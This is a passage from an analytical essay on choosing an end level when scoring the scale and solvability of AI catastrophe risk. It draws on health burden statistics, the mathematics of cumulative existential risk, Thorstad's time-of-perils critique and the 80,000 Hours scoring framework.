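| Europe | 2.2 | 1.7 | 77% |
| North America | 1.4 | 1.1 | 79% |
| World | 2.9 | 1.7 | 59% |

Air pollution causes a larger total loss in Africa than in Europe, but the avoidable loss is more than twice as large in Europe, because so much of Africa's pollution is dust. Avoidable loss is the better guide for a funder who wants to cut emissions, while total loss is better for one who wants to treat lung disease, since patients need treatment whatever they have been breathing. Lelieveld and colleagues also point out that better health care could prevent some of the loss that cleaner air cannot.

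The choice also affects comparisons with other risk factors. Hanigan, Broome and colleagues (2020), in *Avoidable Mortality Attributable to Anthropogenic Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) in Australia*, note that Lelieveld and colleagues put the loss from smoking at 2.2 years. All of that loss is avoidable in principle, because people could stop smoking. Air pollution looks worse than smoking if the comparison includes dust, and less bad if it does not. The ranking of two catastrophic risks can reverse in the same way when an assessor measures one from zero and counts only the reducible share of the other.

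### What carries over to AI risk

The scale of an AI catastrophe is an avoidable burden, not an attributable one, because the catastrophe has not happened and there are no past deaths to attribute. As with the former smoker, though, some of the future risk may already be unavoidable. A company that has let the public download a dangerous model cannot recall every copy, so an assessor who asks what people can still prevent should leave out any risk that those copies have locked in.

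Three of the four levels have fairly close equivalents among the ways of fully solving AI risk. The theoretical minimum corresponds to zero probability. Greenblatt's scenario of ten years of safety work under strong international cooperation is a plausible minimum, since people can describe it in some detail without expecting it to happen. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit rule gives a cost-effective minimum.

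But health researchers choose a level of exposure, then estimate the risk at that level using evidence from large numbers of people. Lelieveld and colleagues could remove fossil fuels from their simulation because 41 long-term studies in 16 countries had followed people who breathed different amounts of pollution. There are no comparable studies of civilisations that spent different amounts on AI safety, so Jones had to assume the shape of the curve that connects spending to risk. Most other assessors don't use a curve and guess the end level directly.

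Health statistics also show how dividing AI risk into smaller problems could lead to double counting. Plass and colleagues show that in the European Union, the separate shares of heart disease due to diet, blood pressure, smoking and other risk factors add up to 269%. The total exceeds 100% because one heart attack can have several causes, and removing any of them might have prevented it. Similarly, if an AI catastrophe would require both a reckless developer and a failure of safety techniques, eliminating either would remove the whole 10% risk in the running example. An assessor who scored the two as separate problems would give each a scale of 10 units, although there are only 10 units to gain in total.

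AI risk lacks a feasible minimum, and this is a serious loss. In health, researchers can often find one by looking at people who are already doing better. Rodgers and colleagues based their target for eating fruit and vegetables on populations with high intakes, such as Greece. *Potential health gains and health losses in eleven EU countries* builds its scenarios for drinking, smoking and weight from levels that some of the eleven countries already have. Hanigan and colleagues estimated Australia's natural level of fine particles from the cleanest 5% of small districts in each state, but conceded that this probably set the level too high because even those districts have some human-made pollution. Such estimates can be wrong, but they start from conditions that already exist, so a sceptic who doubts that a city could have clean air can check a real example.

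No population has reached a low level of AI risk while others remain at a high one. A country with strict rules for AI would still suffer from a catastrophe that began elsewhere, so its risk can't fall far below everyone else's. Even if some country were much safer, a record without catastrophes would not prove it. A good safety record in another industry, such as nuclear power, would not show how low the risk from superintelligent AI could go either.

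Feasible minimums may exist for some smaller parts of the problem. If one company's models produce dangerous instructions once in a million requests and a rival's do so once in a thousand, the first company has shown that the lower rate is possible, and a regulator could reasonably ask the rival to match it. The lower rate would not give an assessor the end level for a scale score, though, because someone would still have to estimate how much it reduces the probability of a catastrophe.

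## Risk in later centuries and from other causes

Suppose people lower the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 1% this century, and it goes back up to 10% in the next. An assessor whose end level is 1% would call the problem solved, but humanity would still be unlikely to last long. An end level is incomplete until the assessor says how long the risk has to stay there and what happens to other risks in the meantime. Both affect V, the value at stake, because a catastrophe destroys less if another would soon have followed. The running example leaves this question out because it fixes V at 100 units.

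Period risk is the probability of catastrophe within one period, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the period risk is r in each of N centuries, the cumulative risk is:

1 − (1 − r)^N

A risk of 10% a century adds up to 65% over ten centuries and more than 99.99% over a hundred. A risk of 0.1% a century adds up to only 1% over ten centuries, but 63% over a thousand.

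The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that people who confuse the two can mistake a huge achievement for a tiny one. He takes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, the future holds about 10 million billion lives. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

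Thorstad replies that this is true only of cumulative risk. The risk per century would have to be about two in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting ten million centuries. Many of the people most worried about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% this century, so it would have to fall about 100,000-fold and stay that low. But this calculation assumes every century is equally dangerous. If humanity were safe after this century, taking a millionth of a percentage point off this century's risk would take the same amount off the cumulative risk, and Bostrom's figure would be about right.

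### Dangers that pass and dangers that last

The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risks and step risks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk lasts as long as some state of affairs does, so the chance of disaster grows with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless somebody deflects it. A step risk comes from moving to a new state and ends once the move is complete.

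Bostrom treats the arrival of superintelligent AI as a step risk. Jones in effect does the same, using a model in which the danger arrives only once. But AI can pose both step and state risks. In the earlier split of the 10% risk, 6 percentage points came from losing control of the first superintelligent systems, which is a step risk. Another 2 points came from misuse, which is a state risk because people could misuse such systems in any century in which they have access to them. An end level of 1% for the step risk doesn't need a time period, but for misuse it could mean 1% this century or 1% in every century from now on.

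In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. This doesn't require zero risk, but any constant risk above zero will almost certainly end in catastrophe if it continues for long enough. To keep the cumulative risk low forever, people would therefore have to keep lowering the risk per period. If the risk were 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, the cumulative risk over the whole future would stay below 2%.

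People alive today cannot achieve this alone. Thorstad points out that if one generation runs a one-in-ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million per generation. Today's generation has little power over what those generations do.

### Adding up the centuries ahead

A simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski shows how later risk affects the value of acting now. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, sets it out with three assumptions: every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, the total risk r is the same in every century, and nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i. Adding these chances together gives the expected number of future centuries, S:

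S = (1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + … = (1 − r)/r

The short form follows from S = (1 − r)(1 + S). Humanity gets nothing unless it survives this century, which has probability 1 − r. If it survives, it gets this century plus the same prospects as before. Solving for S gives (1 − r)/r, which is 9 centuries if the risk is 10%.

If people remove all of the risk for this century alone, humanity is certain to survive the century but faces the same risk as before in each later one. The expected future rises from S to 1 + S centuries, a gain of exactly one century whatever the risk per century, r. For example, it grows from 4 centuries to 5 if r is 20%, and from 999 to 1,000 if r is 0.1%.

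This surprising result holds because a larger risk has two effects that cancel out. It raises the chance that removing this century's risk saves humanity, but it also shortens humanity's expected future afterwards. A catastrophe this century destroys 1 + S centuries in expectation, which equals 1/r, and multiplying that loss by the probability r always gives 1.

The running example's V of 100 units therefore depends on an unstated forecast of later risk. If one unit is the value of one century, V is 100 units when humanity faces a total risk of 1% in each century after this one. If the later risk is 10% per century, V is 10 units, and removing this century's 10% risk is worth 1 unit. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, V is 1,000 units, and removing the same 10% risk is worth 100 units.

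The table starts from a constant 10% risk and shows how many expected centuries people gain by lowering it to various levels for various lengths of time. For simplicity, AI is the only risk included.

| End level, per century | Lasting one century | Lasting ten centuries | Lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 8.6 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 9.9 | 990 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | No limit |

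For a single century, choosing an end level of zero instead of 1% changes the scale by only a tenth, as in the running example with a fixed V. If the end level lasts forever, lowering it from 1% to 0.1% makes the scale eleven times as large, and lowering it to zero makes the scale infinite, which is useless for ranking problems. An assessor who wants to use zero as a lasting end level has to limit how long the future could be, for example to the time the Earth will remain habitable.

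### Whether a high risk makes the work less valuable

Thorstad argues that a high existential risk often weakens the case for working to reduce it, although many people who urge such work believe the risk is high and assume that this strengthens their case. If the risk is otherwise the same in every century, halving this century's risk gains half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%. Cutting it by one percentage point gains 0.05 centuries if it starts at 20%, but 0.5 centuries if it starts at 2%.

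If the risk is high in every century, reducing this century's risk is worth relatively little, even if the future keeps improving. Suppose that value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is a hundred times as valuable as the present one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, but almost 50,000 times if it is 0.2%. Lowering a high risk in every century also adds little. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting a constant 20% risk by a tenth forever adds only five ninths of a century's value.

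Removing this century's risk gains much more if the danger is temporary. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk this century and 0.1% in each century after that. If it survives this century, it will last 1,000 centuries on average, counting this one. It has a 90% chance of surviving, so its expected future is 900 centuries. Removing the 10% risk raises this to 1,000, a gain of 100 centuries instead of one. On 80,000 Hours' scoring, this hundredfold difference is worth four points.

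The idea that humanity is living through a dangerous period that will soon end is called the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, gives a formula for it. If the risk is r for N centuries and much lower afterwards, removing all of this century's risk gains

1 − (1 − r)^N + r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S_safe

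centuries, where S_safe is the expected number of centuries once the danger has passed. The first part is always less than one century. The second can be enormous, but it shrinks as N grows, because humanity has to survive the remaining dangerous centuries to benefit. With a risk of 10% during the dangerous period, the gains are:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
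|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 centuries | 6.9 | 66 | 656 |
| 20 centuries | 2.2 | 14 | 136 |
| 50 centuries | 1.1 | 1.6 | 6.7 |

The last column uses Ord's estimate of the natural risk, so it describes a world in which people have eliminated nearly all the risks they create. Thorstad's own example removes a tenth of a 20% risk that lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. The formula and the paper's table both give a gain of 16 centuries, but the figure in the text is 160.

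Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die before the year is over, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough, and examines three reasons for expecting that it will:

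- **Wisdom:** Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large fall. Even uniting the world under one government would give it at most twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population has.
- **Wealth:** Leopold Aschenbrenner has built an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. In that model, the danger comes from consumption. Thorstad thinks it comes mainly from new technology, including some that people develop for safety. A machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.
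- **Space:** People on other planets would survive an asteroid that hit the Earth. They would be much less safe from a superintelligent AI or an engineered disease, which could follow them.

A fourth reason to expect the dangerous period to end is that AI could put a single body in charge of managing the other risks. Thorstad leaves this reason out because it raises too many questions for one paper, but it may be the most important of the four for scoring AI risk. If AI that people can control would make every later century much safer, an AI catastrophe would destroy a far longer future than we would expect if the risk stayed constant. But a single body with that much power could also become the permanent totalitarian regime that Greaves counts as an existential catastrophe.

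In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that even a modest chance of reaching near-zero risk is enough to make reducing risk extremely valuable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 10% per century for ever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% per century after this one. Removing this century's risk gains one century in the first case and 1,000 in the second, an average of about 101. An assessor who first averaged the two possible later risks would get about 9%, and a gain of only 1.1 centuries. A commenter on the forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* likewise complains that academic critics such as Thorstad pay too little attention to uncertainty about their models.

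The arithmetic supports this reply, but nearly all of the 101 centuries come from the 10% chance of lasting safety. If that chance were 0.1%, the gain would be about 2 centuries. Nobody has a track record of forecasting risk a thousand years ahead, so an assessor could defend either probability. Some philosophers also object in principle to letting small probabilities of vast gains decide what to do.

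Thorstad gives another reason for lowering V, unrelated to risk. Estimates of the future's value often assume that the population will stay at around ten billion or grow. But the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. This would make preventing extinction much less valuable relative to curing malaria, though it would barely affect a comparison between two extinction risks.

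### Two risks at once

Other risks also limit the gain from removing one risk, even within a single century. If two independent risks have probabilities a and b, the chance of surviving both is (1 − a)(1 − b). Removing the first raises this to 1 − b, a gain of a × (1 − b). The gain is smaller than a because the second catastrophe would sometimes have happened anyway. If AI poses a 10% risk and other causes pose 5%, removing the AI risk raises the chance of survival by 9.5 percentage points. Earlier examples gave 10 because they assumed that at most one catastrophe could happen.

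The difference is much larger when both risks are high. With two independent risks of 50%, humanity has a 25% chance of survival. Removing either one raises this to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points, and removing both raises it to 100%, a gain of 75 points. Scoring the two problems separately and adding the results gives only 50 points, because it leaves out the 25% of cases in which both catastrophes would have happened and removing only one would not have saved humanity. Removing the second risk, whichever it is, gains 50 points, twice as much as removing the first.

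Ord argues in *The Precipice* that larger risks deserve more than their proportional share of attention. For example, with independent risks of 20% and 10%, removing the larger raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is 2.25 times the 8 points from removing the smaller. The gap widens if the catastrophes tend to occur together. If the smaller one would only happen alongside the larger, removing it alone would not raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe at all.

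Adding up separate scores for independent extinction risks understates the gain from removing them all, because any one left in place is enough to cause extinction. In the heart disease example, adding up the scores for separate causes overstated the joint gain.

For risks of 10% and 5%, the separate gains add up to 14 percentage points and the joint gain is 14.5. Few assessors would worry about that difference. But even a small risk becomes large if it continues for many centuries. Suppose AI poses a one-off risk of 10%, while other risks stay at 5% in every century. Removing the AI risk gains 1.9 centuries. If the other risks were 0.1% a century, removing the AI risk would gain 99.9 centuries. AI is equally dangerous in both cases, but the scale of AI risk is more than fifty times as large in the second.

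### What later risk does to the price of biosecurity

Thorstad applies this reasoning to a published estimate of how much it costs to reduce the risk of extinction from biological weapons and engineered diseases. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considered spending $250 billion to lower that risk by 1% of its starting level. They assumed that without a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years, so that 10^16 years of life were at stake. The cost of saving one year of life is then:

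cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the $250 billion, N is the expected number of biological extinction events per century, L is the 10^16 years of life, and R is the 1% reduction.

They estimated N in three ways and stressed that all three were rough. The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. The second started from the chance that research on dangerous viruses causes a pandemic, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction. The third extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks.

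Their formula leaves out other risks. Thorstad writes the total risk per century as r and the biological part as b. If the money lowers b by 1% in every future century, it adds

10^12 × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b))

years of life, where 10^12 is the number of years that ten billion people live in a century. Since 0.01b is tiny compared with r, the cost per life-year is roughly $25 × r²/b. If the money lowers b only in this century, the denominator is r instead, and the cost is $25 × r/b.

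The table gives the cost per life-year from these formulas:

| Basis of the estimate | Biological risk per century | Original cost | Lasting cut, r = 20% | Lasting cut, r = 1% | Cut this century, r = 20% | Cut this century, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $0.25 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Virus research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $31 to $1,600 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |
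| Wars and terrorism | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad's published figures match these apart from rounding, except in the survey row. Thorstad lists that row's lower estimate as 0.5% instead of 0.05%, which makes the upper costs in the revised columns ten times too low. The row's lowest cost in the last column should also be $25, not $13, because the biological risk cannot be larger than a total risk of 1%.

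At a total risk of 1%, the lasting cut costs almost the same as in the original estimate because two changes cancel out. A risk of 1% a century shortens the expected future from 10,000 centuries to about 100, which makes preventing a catastrophe a hundred times less valuable. But Thorstad's version lowers the risk in every century instead of just one, and over an expected future of about 100 centuries this makes the spending a hundred times more valuable. The columns for a cut this century include only the first change.

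Thorstad uses $100 per life-year as a benchmark for the best global health charities. At a total risk of 20%, a cut that lasts only this century costs more than that per life-year on all three estimates. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so they might still accept some of the costs in the table.

These prices depend on the assumption that r never changes. If the total risk were 20% this century but 0.1% in every later century, a cut this century would cost about $180 to $500 per life-year on the estimate based on wars and terrorism. That is 200 times less than the $36,000 to $100,000 under a constant r, even though the $250 billion and the estimate of biological risk are the same.

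### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Humanity can go extinct only once but can suffer several smaller catastrophes, so the risks of smaller catastrophes combine differently from extinction risks. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) show why people cannot value these smaller catastrophes one at a time. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen, and each will halve what people can consume. Welfare in each period is −1/C, where C is consumption, so a further loss hurts more when people are already poor.

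Consumption today is 1. If both catastrophes happen, later consumption is a quarter, and total welfare is −1 − 4, or −5. Averting one catastrophe raises total welfare to −3, a gain of 2, and averting both raises it to −2, a gain of 3. The joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains because sparing people one economic disaster does them more good if another has already made them poor. In the extinction example, the joint gain was larger than the sum because saving people from one extinction risk does them little good if another will kill them.

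What people would pay follows the same pattern. They would give up 40% of their consumption to avert either of the two catastrophes and 60% to avert both, less than the 80% the separate figures add up to. If only one catastrophe threatened them, they would give up 33% to avert it. If averting each costs 35%, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but people do best by averting exactly one, because paying for the first leaves them less to spend on the second.

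Martin and Pindyck also applied a fuller model to seven dangers, among them a severe pandemic, a climate catastrophe and nuclear terrorism, using numbers they describe as rough. Averting each danger on its own was worth more than it cost. But with moderate risk aversion, the best policy left out the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With stronger risk aversion, it included climate but left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Choosing the best project first and then adding others doesn't reliably find the best set either. In one of their three-catastrophe examples, the best single project was not in the best set.

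Their model does not cover extinction, since it assumes that people survive every catastrophe and keep consuming. An AI catastrophe in the wide sense might kill everyone or leave survivors in permanent poverty. Other risks would make preventing extinction less valuable, but could make preventing a loss of income more valuable. An assessor who scores AI separately from nuclear war and pandemics should therefore say how large those other risks will be, and whether anyone would survive an AI catastrophe and be exposed to them.

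## When the choice of definition cancels out

Someone deciding whether to pay for one programme can usually ignore the end level, because it cancels out as long as they use the same one for scale and for solvability. The value at stake, V, still matters, because doubling it doubles the value of any cut in risk.

Take a programme that lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δ. If the starting risk is p and the end level is e, the whole problem consists of p − e, and the programme solves a fraction Δ/(p − e) of it. Solving all of it is worth (p − e) × V. Multiplying the two gives:

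(p − e) × V × Δ/(p − e) = Δ × V

The end level, e, does not appear on the right-hand side. A higher end level makes the problem smaller, but the same programme then solves a larger fraction of it, in exact proportion.

The table shows this for a programme that cuts the 10% risk in the running example by 0.05 percentage points.

| End level | Scale | Fraction the programme solves | Scale × fraction |
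|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 units | 0.5% | 0.05 units |
| 0.1% | 9.9 units | about 0.505% | 0.05 units |
| 5% | 5 units | 1% | 0.05 units |
| 9% | 1 unit | 5% | 0.05 units |

If the world already spends $400 million a year on the problem, the programme's additional $40 million raises spending by 10% whatever the end level. The result per dollar is therefore also the same in every row.

This is why 80,000 Hours can let assessors score only 10% of a problem, if they do so consistently. Solving 10% of the running example, measured from zero, is worth 1 unit. The programme achieves 5% of that, or 0.05 units as before. On the logarithmic scoring, the scale score falls by two points and the solvability score rises by two.

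People redefine problems in this way without noticing. As one reader observed in a comment on Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022), fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, yet hardly anyone thinks of world hunger as more than 90% solved. People think only of those who are still hungry, which makes the problem a tenth as large and the share of it that each meal solves ten times as large.

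The proof also requires the whole reduction to lie above the end level. If earlier work had already brought the risk down to 5.02%, an assessor with an end level of 5% would credit the programme with 0.02 of its 0.05 percentage points and give the next programme no credit.

### How scale and solvability come apart

The cancellation fails most simply when people quote scale alone. Charity Entrepreneurship complains in *Why we look at the limiting factor instead of the problem scale* that people often urge others to work on a cause because it is huge, without mentioning tractability again. Suppose another problem has a scale of 7 units. It ranks below AI risk if the assessor measures AI risk from zero (10 units) and above it if the assessor measures from 5% (5 units), although the programme is worth 0.05 units either way.

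A default figure for solvability also lets the choice of end level distort the answer, though less visibly. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), doubling the resources might solve 10% to 100% of a problem where progress is easy, and only 1% where it is slow. An assessor with no better information might well use 1% for AI. Doubling the effort would then be worth 0.1 units with an end level of zero, 0.05 units with an end level of 5% and 0.01 units with an end level of 9%, because the end level changes the scale while solvability stays at 1%.

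Rounding can have this effect even when the assessor thinks about solvability. If a doubling solves 1% of the risk measured from zero, it solves 2% of the risk measured from 5%. But the rows of 80,000 Hours' solvability rubric are a factor of ten apart, so an assessor choosing between 1% and 10% would probably pick 1% in both cases.

The third failure can occur when one person scores the scale and another estimates how much of the problem a programme would solve. For problems that need new techniques, 80,000 Hours recommends judgement calls, ideally based on a survey of experts. An expert asked "what fraction of the problem would this programme solve?" has to assume an end level, which may differ from the one used for the scale score. The next table shows the product of each possible scale and each possible answer for the same programme.

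| | Expert measures from 0 (answers 0.5%) | Expert measures from 5% (answers 1%) | Expert measures from 9% (answers 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale measured from 0 | **0.05** | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Scale measured from 5% | 0.025 | **0.05** | 0.25 |
| Scale measured from 9% | 0.005 | 0.01 | **0.05** |

Only the figures on the diagonal are correct. The assessor has double-counted the hard part of the risk in the figures below it and left that part out of the figures above it. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of a hundred, or four points, and 80,000 Hours treats a lead of that size as reasonable grounds for confidence.

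80,000 Hours' wording allows a mismatch between scale and solvability. It defines solvability as the fraction of the "remaining problem" that a doubling of effort would solve, but its scoring rubric refers to "the problem (defined in Scale)". The two are the same if the assessor measures scale from today's risk, but not if scale includes risk that people have already removed. Suppose past work has cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and a programme solves 0.5% of what remains. An assessor who scores the original problem at 20 units and multiplies by 0.5% gets 0.1 units. This is twice the true value, because the programme solves only 0.25% of the original problem.

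Neglectedness has to match the other two factors as well. In *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a post about back-of-the-envelope calculations with the three factors, Lizka Vaintrob warns that people often score the importance of a broad mission but count only a narrow kind of work as spending on it. In the example, suppose that $100 million of the $400 million goes to technical research and the rest to policy and security. An assessor who counts only the technical work will think that the $40 million programme raises spending by 40% instead of 10%. If they still use a solvability figure estimated for the whole field, they will credit the programme with 0.2 units, four times the correct amount. Vaintrob says that an assessor can adjust any of the three factors to fit the other two, as long as all three are consistent.

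An assessor who is unsure about the end level can also go wrong by multiplying averages, as with φ and the starting risk. The programme is worth 0.05 units whether the end level is zero or 9%. If the two levels seem equally reasonable, the average scale is 5.5 units and the average fraction solved is 2.75%. Multiplying these averages gives 0.15 units, three times the correct figure.

Fin Moorhouse (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, gives an extreme case of the same mistake. A coin toss decides which of two puzzles goes into a box, an almost impossible one with a $1,000 prize or a trivial one with a $1 prize. An attempt is worth less than a dollar, but multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of success (about a half) gives about $250.

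Most of these errors disappear if the assessor asks the expert for percentage points instead of a fraction. Experts who disagree about the end level can still agree that the programme lowers the risk from 10% to 9.95%. But few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.05 and 0.005 percentage points, whereas many would be willing to say whether a field could get a tenth of the way to its goal. An assessor who prefers fractions can still use them by telling the expert the end level.

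### How much solvability can vary

80,000 Hours calls solvability typically the hardest factor to score, so a rule limiting how much it can vary, such as the one Kwa proposes, would be very useful. 80,000 Hours' rubrics allow scale to vary by eight orders of magnitude, neglectedness by six and solvability by four. Kwa thinks solvability varies by only two or three orders of magnitude among problems that people spend time analysing.

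The argument assumes logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of resources solves about the same fraction of the problem. Kwa's baseline is a problem that one doubling has a 10% chance of solving.

1. If a problem is ten times less solvable than the baseline, each doubling solves 1% of it. Solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than this. With a thousand times the resources, humanity would have much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when Kwa wrote.
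2. If a problem is ten times more solvable than the baseline, a single doubling solves all of it. Opportunities like that are rare among problems that are also large and neglected.
3. Most problems therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range.

If Kwa is right, a difference in solvability could offset at most a hundredfold difference in scale, so a problem 300 times as large as another should usually rank higher when both are equally neglected.

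Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns. If the resources needed lie between x and y, with equal probability for each doubling, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x). Each doubling of spending therefore adds ln 2/ln(y/x). If y is a thousand times x, this is 10%, which matches Kwa's baseline. For a doubling to add only 1%, y would have to be about 10^30 times x, and it is hard to think of a problem whose difficulty is that uncertain.

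This supports Kwa, but Cotton-Barratt's formula assumes that the problem has a solution somewhere between x and y. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the 10% falls to 1% even if the range from x to y is not astronomical.

Logarithmic returns are also only a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem. Nobody had spent anything on a COVID vaccine when the disease appeared, but a commenter on Kwa's post points out that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have solved the problem, since $2 million could not pay to distribute doses to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Kwa's exception is a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where the amount that workers haul away is roughly proportional to what they are paid. In Jones's risk function, the reduction in risk also starts out almost proportional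 to spending. If spending a year's GDP halves the removable risk, doubling a budget of a thousandth of GDP removes only 0.07% of it, far below Kwa's range.

### Why the range needs a definition of the whole

Kwa's limits are fractions of a whole problem, so they depend on how the whole is defined. Another commenter writes solvability as u′(R) × R/u_total, where R is current resources, u′(R) is the good that one more unit of resources does, and u_total is the value of solving everything. Changing the end level changes only u_total. Raising the end level from zero to 9% in the running example makes AI risk ten times as solvable. On a logarithmic scale, that increase equals half of Kwa's range, and it involves no claim about how hard the work is.

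The commenter extends this argument to a researcher who will solve AI alignment after 20 years of work. "Solve alignment" and "solve the part that will be finished by tomorrow" require the same work today and have the same resources, but the second is a tiny fraction of the first, so their solvabilities must be enormously different. Kwa replies that anyone who knows the job will take 20 years is no longer ignorant of its difficulty and has no reason to assume logarithmic returns. That is a fair answer to the example, but it doesn't help with end levels, because an assessor can switch between them while knowing nothing about the difficulty of AI safety.

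Vaintrob's "cause-stuffing pump" shows how someone could exploit this. An advocate starts with the problem of vaccinating 100 people, then adds 100,000 others who are almost impossible to reach because they live in a war zone. Importance rises a thousandfold and neglectedness barely changes. Under Kwa's rule, solvability falls by at most a factor of a hundred. The cause now looks at least ten times better, although the next dollar will vaccinate the same people as before.

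Lowering the end level can inflate an estimate in the same way. In the earlier example, a single donor could bring AI risk down only from 10% to 9.99%, so the part within the donor's reach has a scale of 0.01 units. Suppose doubling the donor's programme would remove all of that part. If an assessor instead sets the end level at zero, the scale becomes 10 units, a thousand times larger. The correct solvability is then 0.1%, but the bottom of Kwa's range is 1%, so an assessor who trusts the range will value the doubling at 0.1 units instead of 0.01. This can happen without any dishonesty, because zero is the natural end level for most people and the rule of thumb was meant to save them from estimating solvability.

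### When part of the risk cannot be removed

Kwa excludes problems that may be unsolvable in theory and problems for which nobody has a plan of attack. Teleportation is an example of both. But a risk can be partly removable. Vaintrob thinks no amount of spending on technical alignment research could bring the risk of rogue AI making the Earth uninhabitable down to about zero. Such research might still remove much of that risk.

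The table assumes that Kwa's baseline holds for the removable part of the 10% risk, so that each doubling of resources removes a tenth of that part.

| Removable share, φ | Removed by one doubling | As a fraction of the whole risk | Fraction of the whole removed by ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percentage point | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 points | 5% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 points | 2% | 20% |
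| 0.05 | 0.05 points | 0.5% | 5% |

In the bottom row, a thousand times the resources would solve only 5% of the problem, and one doubling would solve half the minimum in Kwa's range. These figures are low because the removable part of the problem is small. People make progress on that part at the ordinary rate.

Kwa's rule is therefore safer when the assessor applies it to the removable risk and measures scale the same way. Vaintrob similarly recommends redefining the problem to include only what people could expect to solve in the limit, and lowering its importance to match. The assessor then has to estimate φ, which is very hard. Assessors who measure from zero avoid that estimate only if they work out solvability directly. If they take solvability from a rule of thumb, they have in effect assumed that φ is not small.

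### Problems with all of the value at the end

So far, solving a fraction of a problem has meant steadily reducing risk, but some problems have no useful halfway point. Moorhouse contrasts giving cash to poor people, where each 1% of progress is worth about as much as the last, with proving a theorem, where 99 steps out of 100 are worth far less than all 100 if nobody finds the last one. Building a railway is also all-or-nothing, but engineers know roughly what it will cost. Mathematicians in Fermat's time could not have known whether proving his last theorem would take six months or three centuries.

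Moorhouse describes two ways to define "percent solved" for a problem that yields no benefit until it is fully solved. If it means the share of the required effort completed, each step counts as progress, but only the final step has value. If it means the share of the achievable benefit gained, all progress has value, but only the final step makes any progress. Under both definitions, a calculation based only on the next dollar will usually give zero, even if a little more effort after that would secure the full benefit.

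An assessor can avoid this by treating the fraction solved as a chance of solving the whole. Suppose a safeguard, if researchers can get it to work, would lower the risk in the running example from 10% to 4%, and that a half-finished version would do nothing. It might need anywhere from $100 million to $100 billion of research, with each doubling equally likely. The rest of the world will spend $1 billion before AI becomes dangerous. Adding $100 million raises the chance of success by:

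ln(1.1)/ln(1,000) = 1.4%

Success is worth 6 units, so the money is worth about 0.083 units. The choice of end level still cancels out. On average, the money solves 1.4% of a 6-unit problem if the end level is 4%, or 0.83% of a 10-unit problem if the end level is zero.

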